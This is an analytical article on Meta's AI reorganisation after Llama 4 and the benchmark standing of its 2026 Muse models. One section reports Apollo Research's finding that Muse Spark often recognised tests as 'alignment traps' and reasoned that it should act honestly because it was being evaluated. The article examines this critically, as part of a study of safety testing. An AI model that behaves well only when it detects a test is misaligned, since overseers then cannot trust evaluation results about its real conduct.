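Meta had put new people in charge after Llama 4, so Bosworth could criticise that model and praise its successor in the same conversation. The successor was the first model the reorganised group produced.

### How Meta rebuilt its AI organisation

The rebuilding began with Scale AI, a company that hires people to prepare training data for AI developers and test their models. On 12 June 2025 Meta announced that it would pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the company as a 19-year-old student, would leave to join Meta. O'Brien (2025), in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*, compares this with earlier deals in which Microsoft, Google and Amazon hired the leaders of AI start-ups without buying the companies. The stake carried no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal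 for Scale AI stake* (2025), so Meta was presumably paying in large part for Wang and the few colleagues who came with him.

On 30 June, Zuckerberg told staff that all of Meta's AI work would move into Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), with Wang as its first chief AI officer. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, reports that MSL absorbed the existing model, product and research teams and added a new lab to build the next generation of models. Zuckerberg's memo named 11 researchers hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some offers were rumoured to be worth $100 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta was offering signing bonuses of that size, which Meta called a misrepresentation. Goldman added that Wang is not a computer scientist and that Meta's many AI researchers might not welcome his appointment.

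CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025) reported that members of the new lab, called TBD Lab, worked near Zuckerberg's office, stayed off the internal network where Meta's staff usually share their work, and operated like a separate start-up. Chris Cox, the product chief who had overseen the Llama team, lost responsibility for AI after Llama 4. In October, Meta cut 600 jobs from MSL. After these changes, Llama 4's failure was a poor basis for predicting what the new lab would produce, but the lab had no record of its own yet.

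### What Bosworth told Heath and Reuters

Heath wrote about a single model, which Meta had made available to its employees that month, and quoted Bosworth as calling the initial feedback "tremendous". Gairola reported his description of the model as "really good" in one sentence and as "looking really good" in the headline and opening paragraph. "Looking really good" is slightly more cautious, since people tend to say it of unfinished work.

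At the press briefing the same day, Bosworth called several models "very good", according to Reuters, and said the team was "basically six months into the work, not quite even". Meta had announced MSL almost seven months earlier, so he was probably counting from the arrival of the new researchers. He called 2025 a "tremendously chaotic year" of building the lab and its infrastructure and buying electricity, but said Meta's big bets were starting to produce results.

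He also said the technology was not finished. "There's a tremendous amount of work to do post-training," he told reporters, before a model is "usable internally and by consumers". Reuters noted that he was speaking generally about how companies develop AI. The Decoder's *Meta's AI lab ships first models internally after six months* applied the remark directly to the new models. That is a fair inference, but Bosworth didn't say how much work remained on them.

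Bosworth did not say which models Meta had delivered, and the published reports contain no benchmark scores from him and no comparison with another company's model. Outsiders therefore had little basis for checking his praise. "Very good" could have meant better than Llama 4, which was a low bar by then, or level with Gemini 3, which Google had released in November 2025. Matching Gemini 3 would have been a remarkable achievement for a team six months old.

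According to The Decoder, Bosworth also said at an Axios event in Davos that gains between model generations, such as from GPT-4 to GPT-5, were shrinking for everyday questions, although specialised uses such as legal analysis were still improving a lot. If he was right, an employee who tried the new model on everyday questions would have had trouble telling a leading model from a decent one, which makes the employees' enthusiasm harder to interpret.

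### Avocado, Mango and the release plans

In December 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Wang had told staff about two of the models, Mango and Avocado, in a question-and-answer session. According to the summary in The Decoder's *Meta preps "Mango" and "Avocado" AI models for 2026*, Mango would handle images and video, while Avocado was a language model that Meta wanted to excel at programming. Bosworth did not confirm either name in Davos.

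The reported release dates varied. CNBC's sources said that many people at Meta had expected Avocado before the end of 2025, but that its release was now planned for the first quarter of 2026. A spokesperson replied that training was on schedule, with "no meaningful timing changes". Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) put the expected release in the spring. Heath reported that it was planned for the first half of 2026, a range wide enough to allow for a delay of a few months.

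Heath also reported that Meta was still discussing whether and how to publish the new model's weights. CNBC and Bloomberg had said in December that Avocado might be closed, and Bloomberg added that Meta could then sell access to it. CNBC's sources said the lab's new leaders preferred a closed model, and that some people at Meta were upset that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used parts of Llama's architecture in its R1 model.

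The decision would also affect how well outsiders could test Bosworth's claims. Researchers had rerun Meta's benchmarks on Llama 4 themselves. With a closed model, they could only send questions to Meta's service, if Meta offered one, and would have to trust that the company didn't change the model between tests.

### The memo of 20 January

In a leaked internal memo, Megan Fu, a product manager at MSL, made more specific claims about Avocado. The Information reported on the memo on 4 February, and Wallstreetcn's *Meta's next-generation AI model Avocado has completed pre-training* (2026) dates it to 20 January, the day before Bosworth spoke. Avocado had finished pretraining but had not yet gone through post-training. Fu called it Meta's most capable pretrained model so far and wrote that it beat the best freely available models at the same stage. In knowledge, visual perception and multilingual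 work, it could supposedly compete with leading models that had completed both stages.

According to The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year*, the memo also described Avocado as ten times as efficient in its use of computing power as Llama 4 Maverick and a hundred times as efficient as Llama 4 Behemoth. The article attributes the gains to better training data, technical improvements and a changed training method, but doesn't define efficiency. The most natural reading is that the new method could match Maverick's performance with a tenth of the training compute and Behemoth's with a hundredth.

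On that reading, the figures say something odd about Behemoth. Maverick took roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations to train and Behemoth roughly 5.2 × 10^25, so the new method would need

to match Maverick: 2.2 × 10^24 / 10 = 2.2 × 10^23 operations

to match Behemoth: 5.2 × 10^25 / 100 = 5.2 × 10^23 operations

Matching Behemoth would therefore take only about 2.4 times as much compute as matching Maverick, although Meta had used about 24 times as much to train Behemoth. This calculation is rough and leaves out Behemoth's role as a teacher model in Maverick's training. But it fits the reports that Behemoth's training went badly, and it means that Behemoth's inefficient use of compute accounts for much of the hundredfold figure. The tenfold figure is therefore a better guide to how much Meta's methods had improved.

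Fu was writing for colleagues, so she had less reason than Bosworth to impress the public, though product managers do promote their products internally. Her comparison covers only freely available pretrained models, and most of Meta's strongest American rivals keep theirs private.

Press reports of the memo did not list programming among the model's strengths, even though Wang had told staff that Avocado would excel at it. The omission may only reflect the model's stage of development, since programming skill depends heavily on post-training. At the Reuters briefing, Bosworth talked mostly about consumers and the questions people ask every day "with your family, your kids". He had complained that Llama 4 lacked a point of view, but it was hard to tell from the evidence public by early February 2026 what point of view its successor had.

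### What "delivered internally" means

Reuters' phrase "delivered internally" could mean that researchers handed a pretrained model to the colleagues who would do the post-training and build products with it. It could also mean that Meta let employees in general use the model as a chatbot or programming assistant, as companies often do to find faults before a release.

If the model was Avocado, the memo fits a handover between teams. A model fresh from pretraining is awkward to use, and ordinary employees are unlikely to have called it tremendous. Heath reported that employees had access to the model and liked it, which fits wider use better. Most likely, Meta gave some employees an early version with a little post-training, but neither Heath nor Reuters says how many people had access or what they were using it for.

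A model is hard to judge before post-training, even for people who have access to it. Developers often test a pretrained model by giving it several solved problems followed by a new one to solve. This shows what the model has learned, but not whether it will follow complicated instructions, indicate when it lacks an answer or finish a long programming job. Post-training can greatly improve all of these, but it can also go wrong. Differently tuned versions of Maverick ranked second and 32nd on LMArena, so a good pretrained model could still become an excellent product or a mediocre one.

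The employees' feedback may have been too favorable. People who had been using Llama 4 might be impressed by a model that regular users of Claude or Gemini would find ordinary. Employees also had little incentive to harshly criticize a project on which their chief executive had spent billions of dollars.

### Candour or salesmanship

Some evidence supports the charitable reading of Bosworth's contrast, that Meta had changed how it built models and he was being frank about both the old result and the new one. Heath says he and Bosworth discussed how Meta's way of building models had changed. The memo describes improvements in data and training methods, areas where SemiAnalysis had reported trouble with Behemoth. Bosworth volunteered that the work was unfinished, and he repeated his criticism of Llama 4 to Kantrowitz in July, after its successor had come out.

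Zuckerberg was also more modest than a year earlier, when he said his goal was for Llama 4 to lead. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), held a week after the Davos interviews, he said he expected the first models to "be good" but that they would mainly show how fast the company was improving. Meta would then "steadily push the frontier" during the year. When an analyst asked about MSL's progress and its path to a frontier model, Zuckerberg replied that some early indicators looked positive but that he had nothing "particularly concrete to share".

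The less charitable reading is that Bosworth was doing what executives normally do before a launch, criticising a product that had already failed to make the next one sound better. Meta needed to give investors a reason to expect a better model, since it said on the same earnings call that it would spend $115 billion to $135 billion on capital projects in 2026, partly to support MSL.

Meta's history is the best reason to distrust the praise. In the January 2025 remarks that Willison reproduced, Zuckerberg said that a small Llama 4 model had finished pretraining and that the larger model was "looking good too". The larger one was presumably Behemoth, which Meta never released. Bosworth praised the new model at a similar stage and in almost the same words. His criticism of Llama 4 has no such parallel, because Llama 3 had been a success and Zuckerberg had no need to disparage it in January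 2025.

Both readings can be partly true, since an executive can sincerely believe in a new product and still exaggerate, but they lead to different expectations about what Meta would release. Almost any competent model from 2026 would beat one from April 2025, so beating Llama 4 would not help to choose between the two readings. It would be more useful to compare Meta's new models with the rivals available on the day of release.

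If Meta's methods had improved, the new model should come close to those rivals in independent tests. It should do so in programming and reasoning over long texts, where Llama 4 was weakest, as well as in knowledge and image tests, where Maverick was already respectable. It should also be outstanding at something, which Bosworth said Llama 4 was not. Better models should follow within months, because a lab can reuse sound methods.

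If the contrast was mostly promotion, the release would probably be delayed and the model would perform worse than its rivals in most areas. Meta would emphasise the few tests where the model did well, and its executives would soon ask people to wait for the next one.

According to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*, The New York Times reported in March that Avocado had beaten Google's Gemini 2.5 in Meta's internal tests but could not match Gemini 3.0, and that Meta had postponed the model's launch from mid-March to at least May.

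## How the models Meta released later in 2026 compare

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from MSL, on 8 April 2026. It was almost certainly a later version of the model Bosworth had praised in January, although he never named that model. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported that Muse Spark's code name was Avocado, and according to the leaked memo, Avocado had finished pretraining by the day before Bosworth spoke.

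Most of the post-training had yet to be done in January, so we can't judge from Muse Spark whether "tremendous" was an accurate description of the early feedback. The model is a better test of Bosworth's broader claim that the new team's work was going well.

Meta released Avocado three or four weeks later than it had planned, but earlier than the press expected. According to The Decoder, a March report said that the launch had been delayed to May or later and that the model trailed the leading models in logical reasoning, programming and writing. Rajan, Nair and Paul noted for Reuters that Meta's AI leaders had discussed temporarily licensing Google's Gemini to run its products. Either the sources were wrong about the schedule or the last weeks of post-training went better than Meta had feared.

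### The results in April

Meta was much more modest about Muse Spark than it had been about Llama 4. Its launch post for general readers, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), described the model as "small and fast by design" and mentioned larger ones in development. In a technical launch post, also titled *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta admitted to "current performance gaps" in coding and in long tasks that a model carries out on its own. A Meta executive told Axios that Muse Spark was not a new state of the art.

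Unlike Scout and Maverick, Muse Spark is a reasoning model, and Meta kept its weights private. DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama* collected the main results, and the table adds scores from Artificial Analysis' GDPval-AA test.

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (general ability) | 52 | 57 | 57 | 53 (Opus 4.6) | Artificial Analysis |
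| Coding Index | 47 | 57 | 56 | 51 (Sonnet 4.6) | Artificial Analysis |
| GDPval-AA (office work) | 1427 | 1676 | Not listed | 1648 (Sonnet 4.6) | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 39.9% | 41.6% | 44.7% | Not listed | Artificial Analysis |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 81% | Not listed | 82% | Not listed | Artificial Analysis |
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts) | 86.4% | 82.8% | 80.2% | Not listed | Meta |
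| HealthBench Hard (health questions) | 42.8% | 40.1% | Not listed | Not listed | Meta |
| DeepSearchQA (web research) | 74.8% | Not listed | Not listed | 73.7% (Opus 4.6) | Meta |

Muse Spark came fourth on the general index, close behind Claude Opus 4.6. That is a very good result for a nine-month-old lab, and much better than Llama 4's position a year earlier. But all of Muse Spark's first places in the table come from Meta's own tests. Artificial Analysis never ranked it first, although it came within a point of Gemini on questions with images.

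The largest gap was in office work. In GDPval-AA, models produce documents such as reports and spreadsheets, and Artificial Analysis compares the results in pairs to compute a rating like an Arena score. If the scale works like LMArena's, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a lead of 221 points, would win about 78% of its comparisons with Muse Spark, and GPT-5.4, with a lead of 249, would win about 81%. These tasks require a model to plan, use tools and finish a piece of work, so the result is consistent with the weaknesses Meta itself described.

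Meta also reported 58% on Humanity's Last Exam using a "contemplating" mode, in which several copies of the model work on a question at once and combine their answers. This figure isn't comparable with the others in the table because the mode uses more computing power on each question. Meta compared it with rivals' most compute-intensive modes.

### The claim of ten times less compute

The technical post also claimed that Meta's new methods could match Maverick "with over an order of magnitude less compute", meaning less than a tenth. The leaked memo had given the same tenfold figure without defining it. This time Meta explained how it had made the comparison:

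1. It trained a series of small models with the new methods.
2. It fitted a scaling law to the results, which is a formula that predicts performance from the amount of training compute.
3. It compared how much compute the old and new methods would need to reach the same level of performance.

A simple scaling law looks like this, where C is the training compute and k and b are numbers that depend on the training method:

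error = k × C^(−b)

Suppose, as an illustration, that b is 0.05 for both methods. Multiplying the compute by ten then multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which removes only 11% of the error. A new method with a k that is 11% lower can therefore match the old one with a tenth of the compute. Because error falls so slowly as compute grows, needing a tenth of the compute need not mean a dramatically better model.

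The claim is good evidence that Meta had improved its pretraining. Meta credited changes to the model's architecture, optimisation method and choice of data, and Behemoth had reportedly had trouble with its architecture and data. According to Fortune, Meta called Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which the company uses each generation to check its methods before training a bigger model. SemiAnalysis said the Llama 4 team had neglected to test methods on small models before a large run.

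But the comparison is little guide to how good the finished model is. It concerns pretraining, while coding and tool use depend heavily on the training that follows. It also relies on a curve fitted to small models, which may not hold for larger ones. Maverick was a year old, and Meta's rivals had also improved their methods in that time, so Meta could have become ten times as efficient and still be behind.

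Meta also said that Muse Spark was significantly more efficient than "the leading base models available for comparison", which probably means pretrained models with open weights. Outsiders could estimate the compute Maverick used, but they can't for Muse Spark because Meta didn't disclose how many parameters it has.

There is better outside evidence that Muse Spark was efficient in use. Artificial Analysis found that completing its index took Muse Spark about 59 million tokens, compared with 116 million for GPT-5.4 and 158 million for Claude Opus 4.6. During post-training, Meta rewarded correct answers but penalised long reasoning. On some tests, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its reasoning again and improved further.

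### Whether Muse has the focus that Llama 4 lacked

Bosworth had complained that Llama 4 "didn't have a point of view". Muse Spark had a clearer purpose. Meta built it for its own apps and smart glasses, and emphasised health questions, understanding photographs and everyday help. A user could photograph a shelf of airport snacks and ask which had the most protein. A shopping mode drew on posts by people the user followed. Bosworth told Kantrowitz in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were concentrating on work, whereas Meta's focus was "100% on how this helps consumers in their lives".

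Zuckerberg had said similar things about Llama 4 after its release, but Meta seems to have trained Muse Spark, unlike Llama 4, with these uses in mind. It worked with more than 1,000 physicians to prepare health training data, and must have started well before the launch. The model did best on health and images, though it led on HealthBench Hard by only 2.7 points in a test Meta ran itself.

The weak coding results are harder to explain as a deliberate choice, because Wang had wanted Avocado to excel at programming. Muse Spark had a clearer purpose than Llama 4, but some of its apparent focus may only reflect where training succeeded.

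Meta's later models also make the focus look less distinctive. By October, the company was advertising their ability in law, finance and software development as well as their help with daily life.

### Apollo Research's finding

Before the launch, Meta let Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examine a nearly finished version of Muse Spark. According to Meta's technical post, Apollo found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" (recognising that it was being tested) of any model it had seen. In its written reasoning, Muse Spark frequently identified scenarios as "alignment traps" and concluded that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated.

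This is a problem for safety testing. Suppose a tester gives a model a chance to hide a mistake from its user, and the model admits the mistake. That is reassuring if the model would do the same in real use, but much less so if it was honest because it had spotted the test.

Meta replied that Apollo's results do not confirm that this awareness changes the model's behaviour. In its own follow-up, however, Meta found early evidence that the awareness may do so in a small subset of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Meta said none of these evaluations concerned the dangerous abilities or tendencies that affected its decision to release the model. It concluded that the finding needed more research but should not block the release.

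The distinction is reasonable up to a point. Knowing that it is being tested doesn't help a model read charts, so its ability to recognise tests gives no reason to doubt its score on a chart-reading benchmark. But Meta relied on its own investigation to decide how much the problem mattered, and it had an interest in releasing the model. Muse Spark's ability to recognise tests also makes its good behaviour in safety tests weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

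### Muse Spark 1.1 and the models Meta rents

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July. In *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, Weiss (2026) reported Meta's claim that the model surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gave it 51 on the general index, on which the original Muse Spark scored 43. The original had scored 52 in April, before Artificial Analysis changed the index.

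An eight-point gain in three months is impressive, and it brought Meta level with GPT-5.4, which had been well ahead of the first Muse Spark. But the leading models had improved too, with Claude Fable 5 scoring 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 59, so Meta was not much closer to the top.

Muse Spark 1.1 was better value than its rank suggests. *Meta Sparks A Price War* lists its price as $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Muse Spark 1.1 cost $0.26 per task in the index, and among models at least as capable, only GPT-5.6 Luna cost less, at $0.21.

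It also had the highest score of the models compared on MCP Atlas, a test of using software tools over several steps. It passed 88.1% of the time, ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash at 83.6% and Claude Fable 5 at 83.3%. Scale AI runs that leaderboard and Meta owns 49% of Scale AI, so the result should be treated with some caution. On JobBench, which covers white-collar work, the model came second to Fable 5.

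It also did well with human voters, placing sixth with 1490 points on the Text Arena, the current name for LMArena's main ranking. Claude Fable 5 scored 15 points higher, which means voters would prefer Fable 5 in only about 52% of direct comparisons. The released version of Maverick had entered the same ranking in 32nd place.

On the day Muse Spark 1.1 came out, Kantrowitz published an interview with Bosworth. Asked whether Meta would rent models from its competitors, Bosworth answered, "No, we do rent models", and said that some development inside the company uses models from Google, Anthropic or OpenAI. He argued that having a competitive model of its own limits what those companies can charge Meta.

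Using rivals' models is sensible for a business, and Meta had done something similar in 2024, when its internal assistant relied partly on GPT-4. But Meta's developers could use Muse without paying a competitor, so if they were choosing rivals' models anyway, those models were presumably better for some of the work. That fits the coding gap Meta had admitted in April. Bosworth didn't say how much of the developers' work used rivals' models.

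In August, Artificial Analysis found that Muse Spark 1.2 scored 1631 on the second version of GDPval-AA, up from 1371 a month earlier. It ranked fifth, behind models including Claude Opus 5 (1852), GPT-5.6 Sol (1730) and the Chinese model Kimi K3 (1685), but ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. By September, Muse Spark 1.3 had passed GPT-5.6 Sol, 48 to 47, on the general index from Artificial Analysis, which had changed the scale again. Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 53.

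### Muse Wonder

On 12 October, Meta released two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. In *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta claimed state-of-the-art results for "personal and professional agents", models that carry out tasks for people at home and at work. It also claimed the models were good at recalling relevant details from earlier conversations and persisting with difficult tasks.

Independent results mostly support the claim that Meta had reached the leading group. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on Artificial Analysis' index, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5. That same week, Aleinikov (2026) gave scores for the open-weight models in *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3*. Both sets of scores fit Artificial Analysis' September results, so they appear to be on the same scale.

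| Model | Developer | Index score | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | No |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 56 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 56 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 | No |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 48 | No |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 45 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 44 | Yes |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 39 | Yes |

Lambert (2026), who had called Llama 4's Arena results "fake", reached much the same conclusion in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. The article placed the Muse Wonder models behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and level with GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

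The improvement in office work is more striking. On a later version of GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866, Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released later in October, at 1856. Each score has a margin of error of about 25 points, so the three are effectively tied. In April, GPT-5.4 would have beaten Muse Spark in about four of five comparisons, but six months later Meta's best model was about as likely to win as to lose against the leader. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro has open weights, so anyone could download a model that did this work about as well as the best one Meta sold.

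On a harder test, Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Muse Wonder still trailed all three Claude models tested but beat every model from OpenAI and Google. The tax work in it requires models to investigate a client's records and notice issues the client may have missed. An attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the marking criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of the time, Muse Wonder 6%, GPT-6 Astra 4.8% and Gemini 4 Argon 3.2%. Surge AI competes with Scale AI, so it has no obvious reason to favor Meta.

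By October, Meta was no longer competing mainly on price. Muse Wonder costs $4 per million input tokens, more than three times as much as Muse Spark 1.1. Muse Wonder Full was at first available only to subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's programming tool. LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026) judged the models competitive but criticised their pricing and Meta's lack of support for business customers.

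### Tasks Meta trained for and tasks it didn't

In its Muse Wonder post, Meta addressed complaints about "benchmaxxing", or training a model to do well on popular benchmarks at the expense of wider ability.

Meta divided its tests into those for tasks it had focused on during post-training and those for tasks it had not targeted. It then ran Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort and plotted their scores on the targeted tasks against their scores on the untargeted ones.

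Both models did better on unfamiliar tasks when they reasoned for longer. But Muse Wonder Full did better on them than its score on targeted tasks would predict, based on Muse Spark 1.3's results. As an invented example, if both models scored 70 on targeted tasks, Muse Spark 1.3 might score 50 on unfamiliar ones and Muse Wonder Full 55. Targeted training wouldn't explain those five extra points. Meta attributed Muse Wonder Full's better results to a larger and stronger base model, which helps the gains from post-training carry over to new tasks.

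This kind of test is useful, and critics of Llama 4 would have liked to see one in 2025. Only Meta can run it properly, because outsiders don't know which tasks Meta targeted. But Meta chose both groups of tasks, and a task it never trained on may still closely resemble one it did train on. The test also compares only two Meta models, so Muse Wonder Full could generalise better than Muse Spark 1.3 and still generalise worse than Claude. The independent results on GDPval-AA and Surge AI's tax test are more convincing evidence that Muse Wonder Full isn't merely good at the benchmarks Meta favours.

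### The return to open weights

Meta said in April that it hoped to open-source later versions of Muse. It began with Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters. On 15 October it published the weights of the much larger Muse Spark Open, which it described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). This model has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active for each token, and accepts up to a million tokens of text.

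The model is too large for most hobbyists to run, but Meta said it would run on two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 816 gigabytes, so they would fit across the two machines with some memory left over.

Lambert agreed that Muse Spark Open was the strongest American open-weight model "by quite some margin". He estimated that it had helped to halve the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. It still scored only 39 on the general index, against 45 for China's GLM 5.3 and 44 for Kimi K3, also Chinese, both of which had been out for months. But it was cheaper, at $0.84 per task by Aleinikov's figures, compared with about $2 for the Chinese models.

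Muse Spark Open scored so far below Muse Spark 1.3 that some observers suspected safety training had damaged it. Lambert thought it was much more likely a version of the older Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which would have lowered its score on the index by only about one point. Either way, Meta kept its best models closed and released the weights of one that scored 17 points below Muse Wonder Full. With Llama 4, it had published the weights of the best models it released.

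The licence is also stricter. According to Lambert, any company earning more than $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta to use the model in its products. Llama 4's licence had set the limit at 700 million monthly users, which affected only a handful of companies. Products must also display "Built with Muse". The licence restricts the use of the model's outputs too, so developers can't be sure they may use its answers to train other models. Lambert expected many developers to ignore these terms, but called them an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win back users.

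Meta's lead among American open models lasted less than seven weeks. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. Two days later, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked it first among American open models, with 323 points on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, a scale designed for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open models with 337, and Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 175 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, had been 71 days behind.
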